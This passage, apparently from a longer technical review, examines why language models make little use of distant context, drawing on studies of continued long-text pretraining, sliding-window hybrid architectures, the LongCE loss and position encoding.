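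*Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) also found a best window length, in a small GPT-2-style model trained on web pages. Adding context beyond that length raised the loss on new text, even when the context was relevant. The best length grew with the amount of training data, so the optimum of 8,192 tokens probably doesn't carry over to models trained on trillions of tokens.

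Larger models with long windows also do worse on short inputs. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared long-window and short-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 on standard question sets. The long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. A developer who wants a model to do well on ordinary short requests therefore has a reason to limit its long-window training.

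### Continued training on long text

Developers usually train a model with a short window first, then with a longer one in a stage called continued pretraining. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed this stage in Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token. They extended its window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by training it on another 200 billion tokens, three quarters of them from documents longer than 32,000 tokens.

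At several points during training, they briefly fine-tuned a copy of the model to follow instructions and tested it on inputs of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Its score on RULER's question-answering tasks rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 after 100 billion tokens of training. The model could find a single planted sentence almost every time after 20 billion tokens, but its perplexity on the words of the answer kept falling until about 150 billion. Stopping when the retrieval test was nearly perfect would therefore have been far too early.

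The improvement mostly came from strengthening abilities the model already had. Liang and colleagues ranked attention heads by how often they copied the planted sentence into the answer. During the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the top 30 heads stayed in the top 30, and at least 28 did in each later stage.

This result, from a model of realistic size, is evidence that extra training on long text closes part of the gap. It does not identify the cause, because several things changed at once. The new text contained more long distances and probably more cases in which distant text was useful. The team also slowed the RoPE rotation, which suits longer distances, and did not test that change or the mix of documents separately.

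### When nearby text is enough

Hybrid models such as Gemma 4 31B combine full-attention layers with layers that need less compute. Depending on the model, these other layers use a sliding window, are recurrent, or use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state. Comparing hybrids can show whether easy access to nearby text affects how well the full-attention layers learn to use distant text.

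*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* reports that models with larger sliding windows can be slower to learn to use distant text. Qiao and colleagues trained small models on 16,000-token sequences, alternating full-attention layers with sliding-window layers of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. Early in training, the models with 2,048-token windows had much higher perplexity on tokens that depend on distant text than the models with smaller windows, and their heads that retrieve distant information formed later. They call this "Large-Window Laziness". If a 2,048-token window is enough for most predictions, the full-attention layers get little training signal to use text further back. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured influence of earlier tokens fell to a flat baseline beyond about 2,048 tokens, which fits this explanation.

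The disadvantage shrank as training went on, and all the designs ended up at similar levels. Easy access to nearby text therefore delayed long-range skill in these models but did not limit how good it eventually became. The largest models in this comparison had about 217 million parameters.

Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, found a case in which short sliding windows did harm. They trained hybrids of 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 4,000-token sequences, then on 32,000-token ones. The sliding-window hybrids had three layers with 128-token windows before each full-attention layer. After the first stage, they handled inputs beyond their training length better than hybrids with linear attention, but after the second stage the linear-attention hybrids were ahead.

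During the long training, the sliding-window models' loss fell sharply near the start of the text but only slightly further along. The weights that produce queries and keys changed much more in the sliding-window layers than in the full-attention layers, even though the sliding-window layers could not attend beyond 128 tokens. Enlarging the sliding windows for the second stage helped, and of the sizes up to 4,096 tokens, 2,048 worked best in both reported models.

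The two findings are consistent if the best window length depends on the stage. In the first stage, a short sliding window forces the full-attention layers to learn retrieval. Liu and colleagues also found that shorter windows worked better in this stage. In the second stage, the sliding-window layers take up much of the training anyway, so a longer window helps.

### Which cause matters more?

The hybrid results show that the frequency of long distances in training cannot be the only cause. Qiao and colleagues trained every model on sequences of the same length from the same mixture of texts, so each distance occurred equally often for all the models. The models still developed long-range skill at different speeds, depending on how much they could predict without it.

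Another way to test this is to change the loss. Liu and colleagues used LongCE, a loss that gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. The training text and the distances in it stay the same, but using distant text lowers the loss more. LongCE improved long-context performance after the second stage, and combining it with larger sliding windows helped further.

Some evidence suggests that the position signal is a cause. Qiao and colleagues removed RoPE from the full-attention layers of a hybrid model with 128-token sliding windows, so those layers had no position signal of their own. In a 660-million-parameter model, this raised the average score on RULER's retrieval tasks at 16,000 tokens from 65.9 to 82.3 and left scores on short tests unchanged. Without a signal that differs at every distance, a head can probably apply what it learns about matching content at short range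 to long range. STRING also suggests that a model can have the skill to retrieve a fact but fail to apply it at unfamiliar distances.

Distance doesn't explain every failure either. In one of Liang's tests, the team kept the planted sentence 16,000 tokens before the end of the text while adding more and more text in front of it. Before the continued pretraining, the model's perplexity on the answer rose as the text grew. Afterwards it stayed low, so the extra training had also taught the model to ignore irrelevant text, which the count of distances does not measure.

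The most likely explanation is that models get too little useful practice with distant text, because long distances are rare in training and because distant text seldom helps with prediction even when they occur. The evidence for the first cause is more precise, since it includes matching curves from An's two models, but it only covers distances up to 4,096 tokens. Experiments with hybrids and LongCE support the second cause more directly, but only in models of at most about a billion parameters. For a million-token window, the second cause may well be the larger one. In documents that fill the window, a distance of 500,000 tokens is still half as common as a distance of 1, and a developer can find or assemble such documents. It is much harder to find a million tokens of text in which the beginning regularly helps to predict the end.
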